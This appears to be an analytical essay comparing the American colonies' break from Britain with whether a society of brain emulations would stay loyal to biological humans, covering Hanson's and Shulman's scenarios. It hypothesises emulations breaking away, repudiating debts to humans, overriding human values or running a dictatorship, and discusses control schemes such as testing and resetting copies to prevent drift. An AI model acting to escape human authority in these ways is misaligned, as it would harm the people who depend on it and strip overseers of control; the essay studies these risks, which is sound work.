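# Settler colonies that broke from their homelands as a comparison for brain emulations and humanity

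## What are emulations, and why compare them with colonists?

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about the idea for decades, partly because an emulation would be an artificial intelligence that starts out with a human mind. Some of them see this as a reason to trust emulations. An emulation would remember a human childhood, speak a human language and, at first, want what the original person wanted. A whole society of emulations might therefore stay loyal to biological humans, meaning people with ordinary human bodies.

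People have sometimes carried a culture to a new place and later turned against the country it came from. A colony's homeland (historians also say "metropole") is the state that founded it and claimed authority over it. A settler colony is populated largely by permanent migrants from the homeland and their descendants. British India was not a settler colony, because a few officials ruled a very large local population. A break is a colony's rejection of the homeland's authority, by war or by agreement. The thirteen British colonies that became the United States were settler colonies. Most of their free inhabitants shared Britain's language, law and Protestant religion, but the colonies still fought an eight-year war to leave.

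### How an emulation would work

The usual proposed way to make an emulation is to scan a brain, model its parts, and run the model on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson described this early on in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), using the older word "upload" for an emulation. Researchers would first learn what states small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, can be in, and how those states change when neighbouring units act on them. They would then take a real brain apart and record the state and connections of every unit. If the model of each unit is good enough, the emulation should respond to the world as the original brain did. Nobody would need to understand how the brain produces thought. Hanson compares this to porting software, where a programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

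Neuroscientists who work on brain emulation distinguish it from simulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the fullest recent survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write convincingly in the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for loyalty because a simulation could repeat a person's declarations of loyalty without having whatever in the person's brain produced them, and the hope that emulations would be trustworthy depends on their having it.

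Because an emulation would be software, it would differ from the original person in two ways that matter for a comparison with colonists. First, it could be copied. A copy would start with the original's memories and habits, then diverge as its experiences differed. Copies would need no upbringing or training, so, as Hanson pointed out in 1994, their number could grow as fast as factories could build hardware and someone would pay for it. Second, an operator could save an emulation's state at one moment and later restart it from that state unchanged, which no colony could do with its founders. Hanson estimated in *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulations could afford to save such a copy at least once every five minutes of their subjective time.

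Emulations also differ in speed. An emulation's speed-up is how many times faster it runs than a biological brain. Its subjective time, the time it experiences, is calendar time multiplied by the speed-up. At a speed-up of 1,000, about 2.7 subjective years pass in one calendar day.

### Where the research stands

Attempts to emulate brains have so far succeeded only partly, and only with very small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Researchers have mapped its wiring several times, and models that connect this wiring to a simulated body reproduce some of its basic behaviour. The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Modellers have used its complete wiring diagrams to predict how certain circuits respond during feeding and grooming.

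Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of their longer report, that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. No team has recorded the activity of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain individually. This matters because a wiring diagram alone does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning. Reconstructing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the first worm diagram and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

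In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press article published alongside the report, Max Schons calls human-scale emulation "a monumental task". He guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

AI that can do most human intellectual work will probably come before brain emulations. The essay *Digital people could make AI safer* is favorable to emulation but gives it only a small chance of arriving first. Powerful AI could speed up the research, but a laboratory must still preserve, slice, stain and image a physical brain. A 2026 estimate of the cost and speed of emulations says they would arrive at least about six months after such AI, and more likely over a year after. The question about loyalty is therefore conditional. If a society of emulations ever exists, will it stay attached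 to the humans it came from?

### A fast case and a slow case

The answer could depend heavily on how fast emulations run and how many there are, and published assumptions about both differ very widely.

The fast case uses Hanson's assumptions. In *The Age of Em*, emulations run at many speeds, but the typical one runs at 1,000 times human speed, and the economy doubles every few weeks. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, gives his baseline as a doubling at least every month, compared with about every 15 years for the world economy now. An economy that doubles monthly grows roughly 17-million-fold in two years. Nearly all the workers are copies of a small number of people. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that most would descend from "the best few hundred humans", and that the whole era might last only a year or two before something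 else replaced it. A typical emulation would experience that time as one or two thousand years.

Hanson bases his growth rate on how long a factory today needs to produce its own mass in goods, and on a historical pattern in which the shifts to farming and then to industry each multiplied the rate of growth. In a passage that Econlib (2008) reprinted, he reasoned that another such shift would speed growth up by a factor of 60 to 250 and bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The economist Bryan Caplan found monthly doubling the craziest claim in the book. A reader replied in the comments at Econlib (2016) that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a connected building to live in, and that an economy might well double its stock of those in a month. Caplan's doubt seems fair, since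 two past shifts are thin evidence for a law of growth. But the speed-up of emulated minds does not depend on the growth rate. Hanson thinks faster minds would add little to growth, and attributes most of it to factories being able to produce workers as quickly as they produce machines.

The slow case comes from the 2026 estimate, which starts from existing chips. One emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, or their equivalent. It would need that many because the computer must keep the state of every synapse in memory, ready for use, and a human brain has something like 170 trillion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues put the memory for a human-scale model at one to three petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so their figure works out at 12,500 to 37,500 chips, close to the 2026 range. The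 2026 estimate's own figure for the stored synapses, three to five petabytes, would fill more chips, about 37,500 to 62,500. Renting 20,000 such chips costs around $40,000 an hour. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else, and one per cent of them could run 20.

The limit on speed has a different cause. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any starts the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each step, and the calculation alone takes about 11. At ten times, they would have only 10, which is too few. So the speed-up is at most about 5.

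| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speed-up | 1,000 | at most about 5 |
| Number of emulations | billions or more | at most a few thousand |
| Economy doubles | every month | no special speed-up |
| Subjective time in one calendar year | 1,000 years | up to 5 years |
| Calendar time for 176 subjective years, the span from 1607 to 1783 | about 64 days | 35 years or more |

The two cases could be successive stages of one history. In Hanson's scenario, typical speeds also rise early in the era, and hardware designed for emulation might not have the H100's limits. But the fast case depends on Hanson's assumption that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, which is why emulated labour is in such demand in his scenario. AI progress since 2016 has made that assumption out of date. With capable AI already doing the work, there may never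 be a market for billions of emulations, and they seem more likely to start as a small, expensive population. The fast case is still a useful test because it involves extremes of speed and numbers, two of the features that might divide emulations from humans.

### The case for trusting emulations

The main safety argument for emulation is that an emulation would get its goals from a person, whereas engineers who build an AI system from scratch cannot be sure what goals it will end up with, if it has any. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by a non-profit that advises people on careers, lists this among the technology's possible advantages. It also lists people's long experience of understanding human minds, and the early warning that emulations of worms and other simple animals would give before anyone emulated a human.

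The profile is hedged throughout. Human motives might not last in what it calls a "weird, alien digital environment", and humans can be selfish and cruel to begin with. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, puts the second worry more bluntly, arguing that uploads would not be aligned with humans, or with one another, because humans are not aligned with other humans.

The 2026 estimate raises several more doubts and ends by questioning whether emulations would be any more trustworthy than AI. Ordinary drugs and small genetic differences change how people feel, learn and behave, so a model with slightly wrong rules for how synapses change could produce someone who is in effect drunk or insane. Developers can also look inside an AI model far more easily than inside a person, and by the time emulations exist, they will have put much more effort into shaping and testing AI models.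 Finally, even an exact copy of a decent person would live in circumstances that no human has ever faced, and nobody knows whether the copy would stay decent.

Better neuroscience could eventually settle the worry about accuracy, and history has no bearing on it. History is relevant to the worry about strange circumstances, because colonists were ordinary people who migrated into unfamiliar conditions, and there are records of how loyal their descendants were to the homeland.

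### The argument from the colonies

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The settlers of the thirteen colonies shared the culture of their homeland.
2. Certain conditions nevertheless led those colonies, and some others, to break away.
3. A society of emulations would meet the same conditions.
4. So a shared origin with biological humans does not secure the loyalty of emulations.

A further premise usually travels with these and needs its own defence:

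5. A break by emulations would harm biological humans.

Step 4 concludes only that a common origin does not by itself rule out a break. One well-understood case supports this strongly, because the American colonists shared so much with Britain and still rejected its authority. Showing that emulations probably would break away requires much more. We would have to identify which conditions caused the American break, show that colonies without those conditions tended to stay, and then show that emulations would live under the conditions that caused the break. Historians have proposed many candidates. The colonies' culture may have drifted from Britain's, the ocean was wide, and economic interests diverged. The colonists had long governed themselves, they resented taxes from a Parliament in which they had no members, their numbers were growing quickly, and after 1763 they no longer faced a French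 empire on their border. Some of these may have caused the break and others merely accompanied it.

An objector could say that the colonists did not really share Britain's culture by 1776. This would preserve the claim that a common culture produces loyalty, but it does little to show that emulations would be safe. If a century and a half was enough to wear away a common culture, emulations in the fast case would live through that much subjective time in about two months. The objector would then need to explain why emulated minds should drift more slowly than colonial ones did. One possible answer is that emulations could be restored from earlier saved states, and the colonists had nothing like that.

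Premise 5 is separate because a group can leave without attacking anyone. Hanson hopes that humans in a world of emulations would live much as retirees do now, on their savings and mostly left alone. In his account, those savings are largely claims on the new economy, including loans to emulations and shares in the firms that lend to them. A peaceful break could still ruin many people if the emulations refused to repay their debts.

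### Hanson on separation and revolt

The passage closest to the colonial argument comes near the end of Hanson's 1994 essay, where he asks what would happen if uploads decided to take over by force, refusing to repay their loans and seizing other property. He first responds by asking the same about existing groups. Children could refuse to repay their student loans or fund their parents' pensions, and short people could rise up tonight and kill all the tall ones. Most societies contain many groups that could seize power if their members acted together, yet such revolts are rare, and Hanson gives two reasons. Short people know that once one group has massacred another, blond people might be next, and nobody can tell where it would stop. Short people are also thoroughly mixed in with everyone else, so some of their best friends are tall.

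He then says that violence is more common between groups that geography or culture keeps apart. Neighbouring nations have gone to war, ethnic minorities have revolted against governments run by other ethnic groups, and slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled.

Hanson concludes from this contrast that the best way to keep the peace would be to integrate uploads as fully as possible, letting them live and work among ordinary people and letting the two groups lend and sell to each other through the same institutions. He thinks it might be ill-advised to banish uploads "into space, the seas, or the attic" to spare other people's feelings. It might be particularly unwise to tax uploads unusually heavily or to treat them as property, whether as software that someone owns or as slaves. Elsewhere in the essay, though, he prefers taxing uploads to banning them if voters insist that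 politicians do something. A footnote extends the reasoning to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

Hanson supports this with familiar examples but offers no count of wars or revolts. The examples also make it hard to tell whether separation or bad treatment leads to conflict. Slaves lived apart from their masters, but they had a far more obvious reason to rebel, and ethnic minorities that revolt have often suffered under the governments they fight. Settler colonies, which Hanson does not mention, can help distinguish the two causes. The free settlers of Massachusetts and Virginia lived an ocean away from Britain, but they were culturally close to it and nobody held them as slaves. The thirteen colonies are therefore a good place to test whether distance can break a bond between peoples who are otherwise alike.

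The essay is in some tension with the society Hanson went on to describe. In *The Age of Em* he still recommends mixing the institutions of humans and emulations. But his emulations crowd into a few hot, dense cities, spend most of their time in virtual reality and leave the rest of the Earth to humans. Most of them also think a thousand times faster than humans, too fast for ordinary conversation with them. The two groups therefore live largely apart, even though neither has banished the other. In the MIT IDE interview Hanson even used the language of settlers, suggesting that children be taught to be ready to "emigrate" to the new civilisation.

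### Who else has made the comparison

No author seems to have compared settler colonies with emulations at any length. This report therefore combines work by historians on why colonies left their empires with work by economists, philosophers and AI researchers on what emulations would be like. This calls for some caution, because the historians were not writing with emulations in mind, and few of the people who write about emulations have tested their ideas against colonial history.

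The most similar argument comes from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose 2020 book *Dark Skies* holds that settling the solar system would endanger humanity. According to Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, he reasons that settlements on Mars or in orbit would be too far apart for a single government. Their people would adapt to different surroundings, through technology and eventually through biology, and their values and bodies would diverge. These differences would fuel conflict, and Earth would be easy to attack and hard to defend because it lies at the bottom of a deep gravity well.

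Deudney's argument is broadly the same as the argument from the colonies, except that it already includes harm to the homeland. Both have the same weakness, which is that growing apart does not by itself lead to war. Much of the danger Deudney foresees comes from particular weapons, such as asteroids that one side steers towards the other. Deudney also draws a different lesson from the colonial past, about rival groups of settlers who fight each other over a new frontier. Fenwick notes that the book contains little about digital people, although many who expect humanity to spread through the galaxy think digital people would be the ones to do it.

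### The thirteen colonies in dates

The thirteen colonies lay along the Atlantic coast of North America, from New Hampshire in the north to Georgia in the south.

- **1607:** English settlers found Jamestown in Virginia, the first lasting English settlement in North America.
- **1619:** Virginia's first elected assembly meets.
- **1651:** Parliament passes the first of the Navigation Acts, which reserve much of the colonies' trade for English ships.
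- **1733:** Settlers arrive in Georgia, the last of the thirteen colonies.
- **1763:** France cedes Canada to Britain at the end of the Seven Years' War.
- **1765:** Parliament passes the Stamp Act, a tax on the colonies' legal papers and newspapers, and repeals it a year later.
- **1773:** Colonists throw a cargo of East India Company tea into Boston harbour.
- **1774:** Parliament punishes Massachusetts with the Coercive Acts, and twelve colonies send delegates to the First Continental Congress.
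- **1775:** War begins with fighting at Lexington and Concord in Massachusetts.
- **1776:** The Second Continental Congress declares the colonies independent.
- **1783:** Britain recognises the independence of the United States in the Treaty of Paris.

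## Had the colonists' culture drifted from Britain's?

The argument from the colonies begins with the claim that the settlers shared their homeland's culture. That claim could be false, because the people who emigrated may never have been typical of Britain, or their descendants may have changed so much by 1776 that little of the common culture was left. Both problems could also arise with emulations, since somebody would choose whose brains to scan, and the emulations would keep changing after the scan.

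### The people who emigrated

The political scientist Louis Hartz argued in *The Founding of New Societies* (1964) that a settler society grows from one fragment of the society that founded it. Europe contained feudal, liberal and radical groups, and conflict between them kept changing its politics. A group that emigrated left its opponents behind, so its ideas met little resistance in the colony and hardened into what everyone there took for granted. Hartz traced French Canada and Latin America to feudal fragments, the thirteen colonies to a liberal one that prized property and individual rights, and Australia to the working-class radicalism of the nineteenth century. On his account, a colony can become unlike its homeland without changing much, because the homeland keeps changing.

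*Albion's Seed* (1989), by the historian David Hackett Fischer, describes four large migrations to the thirteen colonies from different parts of Britain and Ireland. Fischer argued that each group brought its own region's speech, worship, family customs and idea of liberty to a different part of America, and that these lasted for generations.

| Years | From | To | Who went | Idea of liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
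| 1629–1640 | Eastern England | Massachusetts | Puritan families | A godly community's freedom to live under its own strict laws |
| 1642–1675 | Southern and western England | Virginia | A small royalist elite and many indentured servants | A gentleman's right to rule others and have no one rule him |
| 1675–1725 | North Midlands and Wales | Delaware Valley | Quakers | Allowing others the freedom one claims for oneself |
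| 1718–1775 | Northern Ireland and the Anglo-Scottish borders | Appalachian backcountry | Mostly poor Protestant families | As little outside interference as possible |

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Colonial Origins of American Identity* (2005) also starts from four notions of liberty among British colonists to explain why the Revolution occurred.

The founders were therefore a selected sample of the British, and colonial society never matched Britain's. Hardly any titled noblemen settled in the colonies, and no bishop of the Church of England did. Even so, most settlers remained "stubbornly 'English'" throughout the seventeenth century, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Colonial Identity*.

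Selection explains the break poorly, however. During the English Civil War of the 1640s, Virginia's leaders favoured the king and those of Massachusetts favoured Parliament. If a colony's founders fixed its loyalties, the two colonies should have taken opposite sides again in the 1770s, but they led the resistance together. Hartz's theory has a similar problem with the Loyalists, the colonists who sided with Britain. *The View at Two Hundred Years*, historian Wallace Brown's survey of research on the Loyalists, first presented in 1969, notes that Hartz and his collaborator Kenneth McRae saw less difference between Loyalists and patriots than some of their critics did. But if both sides came from much the same fragment, the fragment cannot explain why only one of them wanted to leave.

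### Becoming more British

The historian John Murrin argued that the colonists were more British by the 1760s than ever before, which would count against cultural drift as the cause of the break. Origins' *The Old Informing the New*, a review of his collected essays, sets out the argument. Many seventeenth-century settlers had left to escape England's political and religious crises, and they built societies to suit themselves. In the eighteenth century Britain became stable, and colonists began to imitate it. Rich colonists modelled themselves on the British gentry and felt closer to them than to their poorer neighbours. Colonists also grew more attached to the Protestant monarchy. In Murrin's view, they quarrelled with Parliament because they considered themselves equal to other Englishmen and believed that Parliament was not treating them that way.

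Murrin's essay "A Roof without Walls" (1987) extends this argument past independence, saying that Americans built a national government before they had much of a national identity. The roof is the federal Constitution of 1787, and the missing walls are the sense of nationhood that would normally support it. *Self-Evident Walls*, an article on histories of race and nation, calls Murrin's essay a corrective to the myth that an American identity stretched far back into the colonial period.

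In *Ideology and Nationalism on the Eve of the American Revolution* (1997), the historian T. H. Breen explains how people an ocean away could have become more British. From about the 1740s, British traders sent the colonies large quantities of household goods, and Benjamin Franklin remarked in 1760 that Americans were bound to know and care about the country they chiefly traded with. British regulars came to fight the French, English preachers toured, and colonial newspapers portrayed Britain as the most polite and progressive society in the world. In the same years, a new and noisy patriotism spread through Britain, and the colonists joined in. In 1748 a ten-year-old Boston girl, Sarah Silsbe, embroidered on her sampler that she belonged "to the English nation". In 1764 a New Hampshire newspaper editor hoped his paper would unite Englishmen, Welshmen, Scotsmen, Irishmen and the "loyal American"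 as British brothers. Breen also cites the historian Jack Greene, who found no sign of an American national consciousness before the revolutionary period.

In Breen's view, the new patriotism was really English. People in England could think of the Welsh as members of their nation, and with some effort the Scots, but not the Irish or the colonists. Richard Merritt's survey of colonial newspapers found that English writers were regularly calling the colonists "American" from 1763, a decade before the colonists regularly used the word for themselves. Colonists resented the change. John Adams, writing in 1765 as a plain farmer called Humphry Ploughjogger, protested that "we are as handsome as old English folks, and so should be as free". Silas Downer complained in Rhode Island in 1768 that the English now spoke of "our colonies", as if colonists were the subjects of other subjects, which he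 thought more humiliating than being ruled by an absolute monarch.

Breen strengthens the case by comparing the colonists with two other peoples on the edge of the empire. Scots had also worried about their standing after their union with England in 1707, but the union brought them trade and prosperity, and they became some of the loudest British patriots. Protestants in Ireland, like the colonists, claimed the rights of Englishmen. When the English made it clear that they did not see them as equals, these Protestants began to insist that they were Irish. But they did not break away, because they were a minority ruling a Catholic majority and needed English help to stay in power. So being treated as inferior could make a loyal people resentful, but resentment alone was not enough to cause a revolution.

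There are reasons for caution about this account. Most of Breen's witnesses were writing pamphlets and newspaper pieces to claim the rights of Englishmen, so they had a motive to stress how English they were, though Sarah Silsbe presumably had no such motive. The historian J. C. D. Clark rejects the whole approach. He sees the Revolution as a conflict over religion and law within a shared culture, and rejects both American nationalism and a reaction against English nationalism as causes. Breen thinks Clark overstates the case. Their disagreement hardly matters for the comparison with emulations, since neither historian thinks the colonists rebelled because they had stopped being British.

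If Breen and Murrin are right, a common culture can even make a break more likely. The colonists judged their treatment by English standards, the only ones they had, and found it insulting. Spain later gave its American-born subjects a similar grievance by keeping them out of high office. Emulations would begin with human ideas about what people are owed, and many would remember being citizens with a vote and a bank account. A law that treated them as somebody's software would take away far more than the colonists lost. Resentment of unfair treatment is also a human value, though people who hope that shared values would keep emulations loyal are usually thinking of kindness or honesty.

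### Signs of an earlier American identity

Some historians put more weight on differences that had built up before 1776. The University of Texas at Austin's *Forging a Distinct American Identity* lists several. The colonies had no titled nobility, and accent and dress did not mark rigid classes as they did in Britain. The population was growing much faster than England's. Puritan ministers had long told their congregations that their communities had a special destiny. *National Identity and the American Revolution* (2012) is a post on The Junto, a blog by historians of early America. In the comments, a researcher writing a dissertation on colonial memory suggested that the colonists had been slowly detaching from British culture for decades, which made room for a new identity.

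This evidence is compatible with Murrin's and Breen's, because people can change how they live without changing what they call themselves. A Connecticut farmer in 1760 lived in a society with no lords and plenty of land, and would still have called himself British. But the timing counts against drift as the main cause of the break. Most of these differences were already old in 1760, when the colonists were cheering British victories over France. Loyalty collapsed within the next fifteen years, and a century of gradual change cannot explain that by itself, though it may have made a separate identity easier to adopt once the quarrel had begun.

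That identity seems to have come late. The Texas page itself says that it did not fully form until the end of the Revolution. The Junto's post notes that the two sides at first called each other Whigs and Tories, the names of British parties. Patriot leaders kept their appeals to the nation vague because a narrow definition of an American would have split their coalition. According to a review of her book in The New York Review of Books, the historian Joyce Appleby thinks that Americans born in the first two decades or so after independence in 1776 created much of the national identity.

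### Did people who remembered Britain stay loyal?

Another test of the effect of a shared culture is to compare colonists who had grown up in Britain with those who had never seen it. If attachment depends on memories of the homeland, the immigrants should have been more loyal.

After the war, Britain appointed commissioners to compensate Loyalists for their losses. In *The King's Friends* (1965), Wallace Brown analysed 2,908 of the claimants and found that slightly more than half were immigrants. Immigrants were a much smaller share of the colonial population, so Brown concluded that they had been more likely than native-born colonists to side with Britain.

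Figures from the patriot side suggest the same. The Journal of the American Revolution's *A Demographic View of the North Carolina Continental Line, 1775–1783* (2021) covers veterans of that state's regular regiments who later applied for pensions. Just over 6 per cent of those who gave a birthplace were born abroad. The journal's *A Demographic View of the Georgia Continental Line and Militia* (2022) puts the figure at nearly 8 per cent for Georgia, where nearly two-thirds of applicants gave a birthplace. Its *Scotland and the American Revolution* (2013) reports that Scottish emigrants became Loyalists more often than not, and that many joined the regiments the British raised in America.

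The gap between half and 6 or 8 per cent is huge, but the samples exaggerate it. A Loyalist had to have lost property to file a claim, and it helped to have left the country. Immigrants often had family in Britain to go back to, while Loyalists born in America had more reason to stay and keep quiet. Brown says many of those who stayed did keep quiet. The pension lists, in contrast, overrepresent men born in the colonies. Congress opened most of these pensions decades after the war, when only men who had been young in the 1770s were still alive to apply, and young men were more likely to have been born in the colonies. Also, only 13 per cent of the North Carolina applicants gave a birthplace.

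The claims are unreliable in other ways too. The historian Christopher Minty, in *A List of Persons on Long Island*, points out that claimants wanted money, embellished their stories, and had friends and relatives back them up. He concludes that the claims cannot represent Loyalists as a group. Minty instead uses a record of the 2,709 men of Suffolk County, New York, who swore allegiance to the king in November 1778. The British recorded each man's age and occupation, which left less room for embellishment. But they did not record birthplaces, and many of the men presumably swore to stay out of trouble, since the British army was occupying the county. Most people in Suffolk had supported the rebellion, yet the number of men who swore in Easthampton was equal to 86 per cent of the adult men counted there two years earlier.

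Immigrants probably were more loyal, but nobody can say by how much, and memory may not have been the reason. Many of them lived in port cities, where British troops were often close by and royal officials and merchants had jobs and trade to protect. Immigrants could also remember their homeland without liking it. Ireland was the most common foreign birthplace among the Georgia patriots. Thomas Paine had lived in England until he was 37 and had been in America for little more than a year when he published the most famous pamphlet in favour of independence.

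If memory did matter, the finding is encouraging about emulations. By 1776 most colonists had been born in America and knew Britain only at second hand. Every emulation of an adult, even the thousandth copy, would be more like an immigrant, because it would remember a human childhood as its own. Hanson expected in 1994 that emulations would be made from adults for some time, because early technology probably couldn't produce a baby's brain from scratch, and children would be a poor investment when an employer could copy a trained adult. He later told MIT IDE that an emulation might work for about a subjective century before it had to retire to a slower speed. By then its human life would be a small and distant part of what it remembered, though it would still remember that life firsthand.

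### Whom would anyone copy?

The people who became emulations could be a far narrower sample than the people who became colonists. Hanson's few hundred originals would be far fewer than the roughly 20,000 Puritans in Fischer's first migration. In his 1994 essay, Hanson thought the number might be even smaller. If scanning a brain cost much more than copying an emulation, the first few dozen emulations would gain experience and a reputation before any others arrived, and billions of their copies might then fill almost all the jobs.

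He also described how selection would work. Suppose a contract lawyer becomes an emulation and is willing to make copies of herself as long as each copy earns enough to find life worth living. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes wages down, so she stops when wages reach the lowest level she would accept for a copy. Another lawyer who accepts less will keep copying, and wages will fall further. In the end, most contract lawyers are copies of the capable person who will work for the least. Lenders would speed this up by looking for people with "extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay the cost of creating them. The values of the population could therefore change very quickly even if no individual changed.

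Bryan Caplan thinks this selection would make emulations so docile that they would "pose no serious threat to mankind". In his review of *The Age of Em* at Econlib, he asks why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. He also criticizes Hanson for often predicting what emulations would do from what people usually do, because the emulations would be copies of people picked for being unusual.

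Virginia's history gives some reason to doubt Caplan's argument. Most of the colony's early white settlers came as indentured servants, who had agreed to work for years without wages in return for their passage. Their willingness to accept such hard terms did not make the colony docile in 1776. But their children and grandchildren were different people, whereas copies of an emulation would start with the original's temperament, so the argument is stronger for emulations than it would have been for colonists.

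It is weaker on whom the emulations would obey, because an obedient employee is safe for humans only if the boss is. In Hanson's scenario, humans have all retired and emulations fill nearly every job, presumably including management. Some emulations would have to bargain, compete and give orders, and employers would not choose the most docile people for those jobs. A workforce that never questions instructions could make a takeover easier for whoever was giving them. In colonial Virginia, the planters started the Revolution, not the servants and tenants.

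The slow case leaves more room to choose whom to copy. Emulations would be so few and so expensive that wages would have little to do with the choice, and a government or company could select for decency or for attachment to other people. Hartz's and Fischer's work suggests that such choices can have lasting effects, but the example of Massachusetts and Virginia suggests that they would not determine whether the group stayed loyal.

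### Restarting emulations before they drift

An operator could also use saved states to keep emulations as they were at the start. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gives the fullest proposal for doing this.

1. The operator saves the state of an emulation. Every copy made from that saved state starts with the same motives and loyalties.
2. The operator runs some copies and tests them thoroughly, with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the software while it runs.
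3. If the copies prove trustworthy, the operator uses the same saved state to make as many workers as needed.
4. After a limited time, before experience can change a worker's values, the operator deletes it and starts a fresh copy from the saved state.

If the limit were one subjective month, the operator would have to replace each worker every 43 minutes at a speed-up of 1,000, or every six days at a speed-up of 5.

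The scheme needs emulations that accept being deleted. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He thinks suitable people already exist. Some philosophers hold that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and someone who agrees might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Competition would favour such groups, because an operator who can freely delete copies can always use a worker at its freshest and can test training methods on thousands of copies, keeping only the best.

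Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. His main objection is that workers learn on the job. Copies assigned to different tasks would adapt to them, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An operator who keeps returning to a single saved state would have a worker that is fairly good at everything but worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also thinks that making people much more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility, because evolution and culture have been fitting them into loyal teams for a very long time. Values may be spread across a mind, which could make differences in them expensive to find and remove. Large organisations have seldom managed to make all their members want the same things. Hanson expects property rights and contracts to bring most of the benefits of cooperation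 at lower cost. For example, an emulation could agree before copying itself that a copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

Hanson's point about learning seems right, and the colonies illustrate it. If Virginia could have reset its settlers every few years to how they were in 1607, they would have stayed thoroughly English but never learned to grow the tobacco that kept the colony going. Shulman's paper allows for saving a new state after a worker has learned something useful. But whatever changed the worker's skills may also have changed its loyalties, so the operator would have to test it again. To limit drift, the operator would therefore have to give up some learning.

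The rest of Hanson's reply is mostly about whether competition alone would produce superorganisms. A government that feared a break might accept less productive workers if they were reliable, at least in the army and the police. Even in Hanson's scenario, most copies last only a few hours before they end or retire, so most would have little time to drift. The risk would come from the minority that kept running, since they would supply the next saved states.

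Restarting would not remove the cause that Breen and Murrin emphasise, though. They argue that the colonists still believed in English rights and became angry because Britain treated them as inferiors. An emulation could pass every test of loyalty, start each month with the same values, and still conclude from the day's news that humans had betrayed it. The other copies would probably conclude the same. Over a few decades in the slow case, a group that kept returning to one saved state would also become something like Hartz's fragment, holding the opinions of the year of the scan while the humans around it changed.

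What the tests check for also matters. The members of Shulman's superorganism are loyal to the group's shared aims, which need not include the welfare of humanity. He says such groups could increase the risk that emulations would override human values. Copies of one saved state could staff an entire army and bureaucracy, and use them to protect a liberal constitution or to run a permanent dictatorship. He imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. Self-interested individuals would be horrified, but a superorganism might regard the losses as routine because it could rebuild its numbers from saved states. Shulman suggests selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations with great care, while humans can still influence their loyalties.

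## Did distance cause the break, and is running speed a kind of distance?

Careful selection and testing would work only while humans could keep up with what emulations were doing. Britain had trouble keeping up with its colonies. The politician Edmund Burke urged the House of Commons to make peace with them in his *Speech on Conciliation with the Colonies* on 22 March 1775, four weeks before the war began. He gave six causes for the Americans' fierce attachment to liberty. Five were about the colonists themselves: their English descent, their elected assemblies, the dissenting Protestantism of the north, the slaveholders' pride of the south and a widespread taste for studying law. The sixth was the ocean, which delayed communication. "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution," Burke said, and failing to explain one point quickly could ruin a whole policy.

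Burke thought every large empire had trouble governing its distant provinces. The Ottoman sultan could not govern Egypt or Kurdistan as he governed Thrace, close to his capital, so he allowed them more freedom in order to keep any control at all. Spain did much the same in its provinces. A Victorian editor, in notes to the Econlib edition, objected that Burke had generalised from two weak empires. The editor argued that Russians obeyed the tsar as readily on the Pacific coast as on the Baltic, and that Britain governed as firmly on the Ganges as on the Thames. But the editor wrote in the age of the telegraph, and neither Siberia nor India had elected assemblies that could organise resistance.

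Emulations that ran much faster than humans would also experience a long wait for any human answer. How much this matters depends on how slow communication affected British rule.

### How delay weakened British rule

When messages travel slowly, a government acts on old information and its orders arrive late. Local people then have to set up their own institutions to handle whatever cannot wait. The messages below show roughly how long each side went without news from the other.

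| Message | Sent | Received | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First news of the Boston Massacre | Boston, about 6 March 1770 | London, 22 April | 47 |
| General Gage's report of Lexington and Concord | Boston, 24 April 1775 | London, 10 June | 47 |
| The colonists' report of the same fighting | Salem, 28 April 1775 | London, 28 or 29 May | 30 or 31 |
| Olive Branch Petition | Philadelphia, signed 8 July 1775 | London, 14 August | 37 |
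| News that the king would not answer it | London, 1 September 1775 or soon after | Philadelphia, 9 November | up to 69 |

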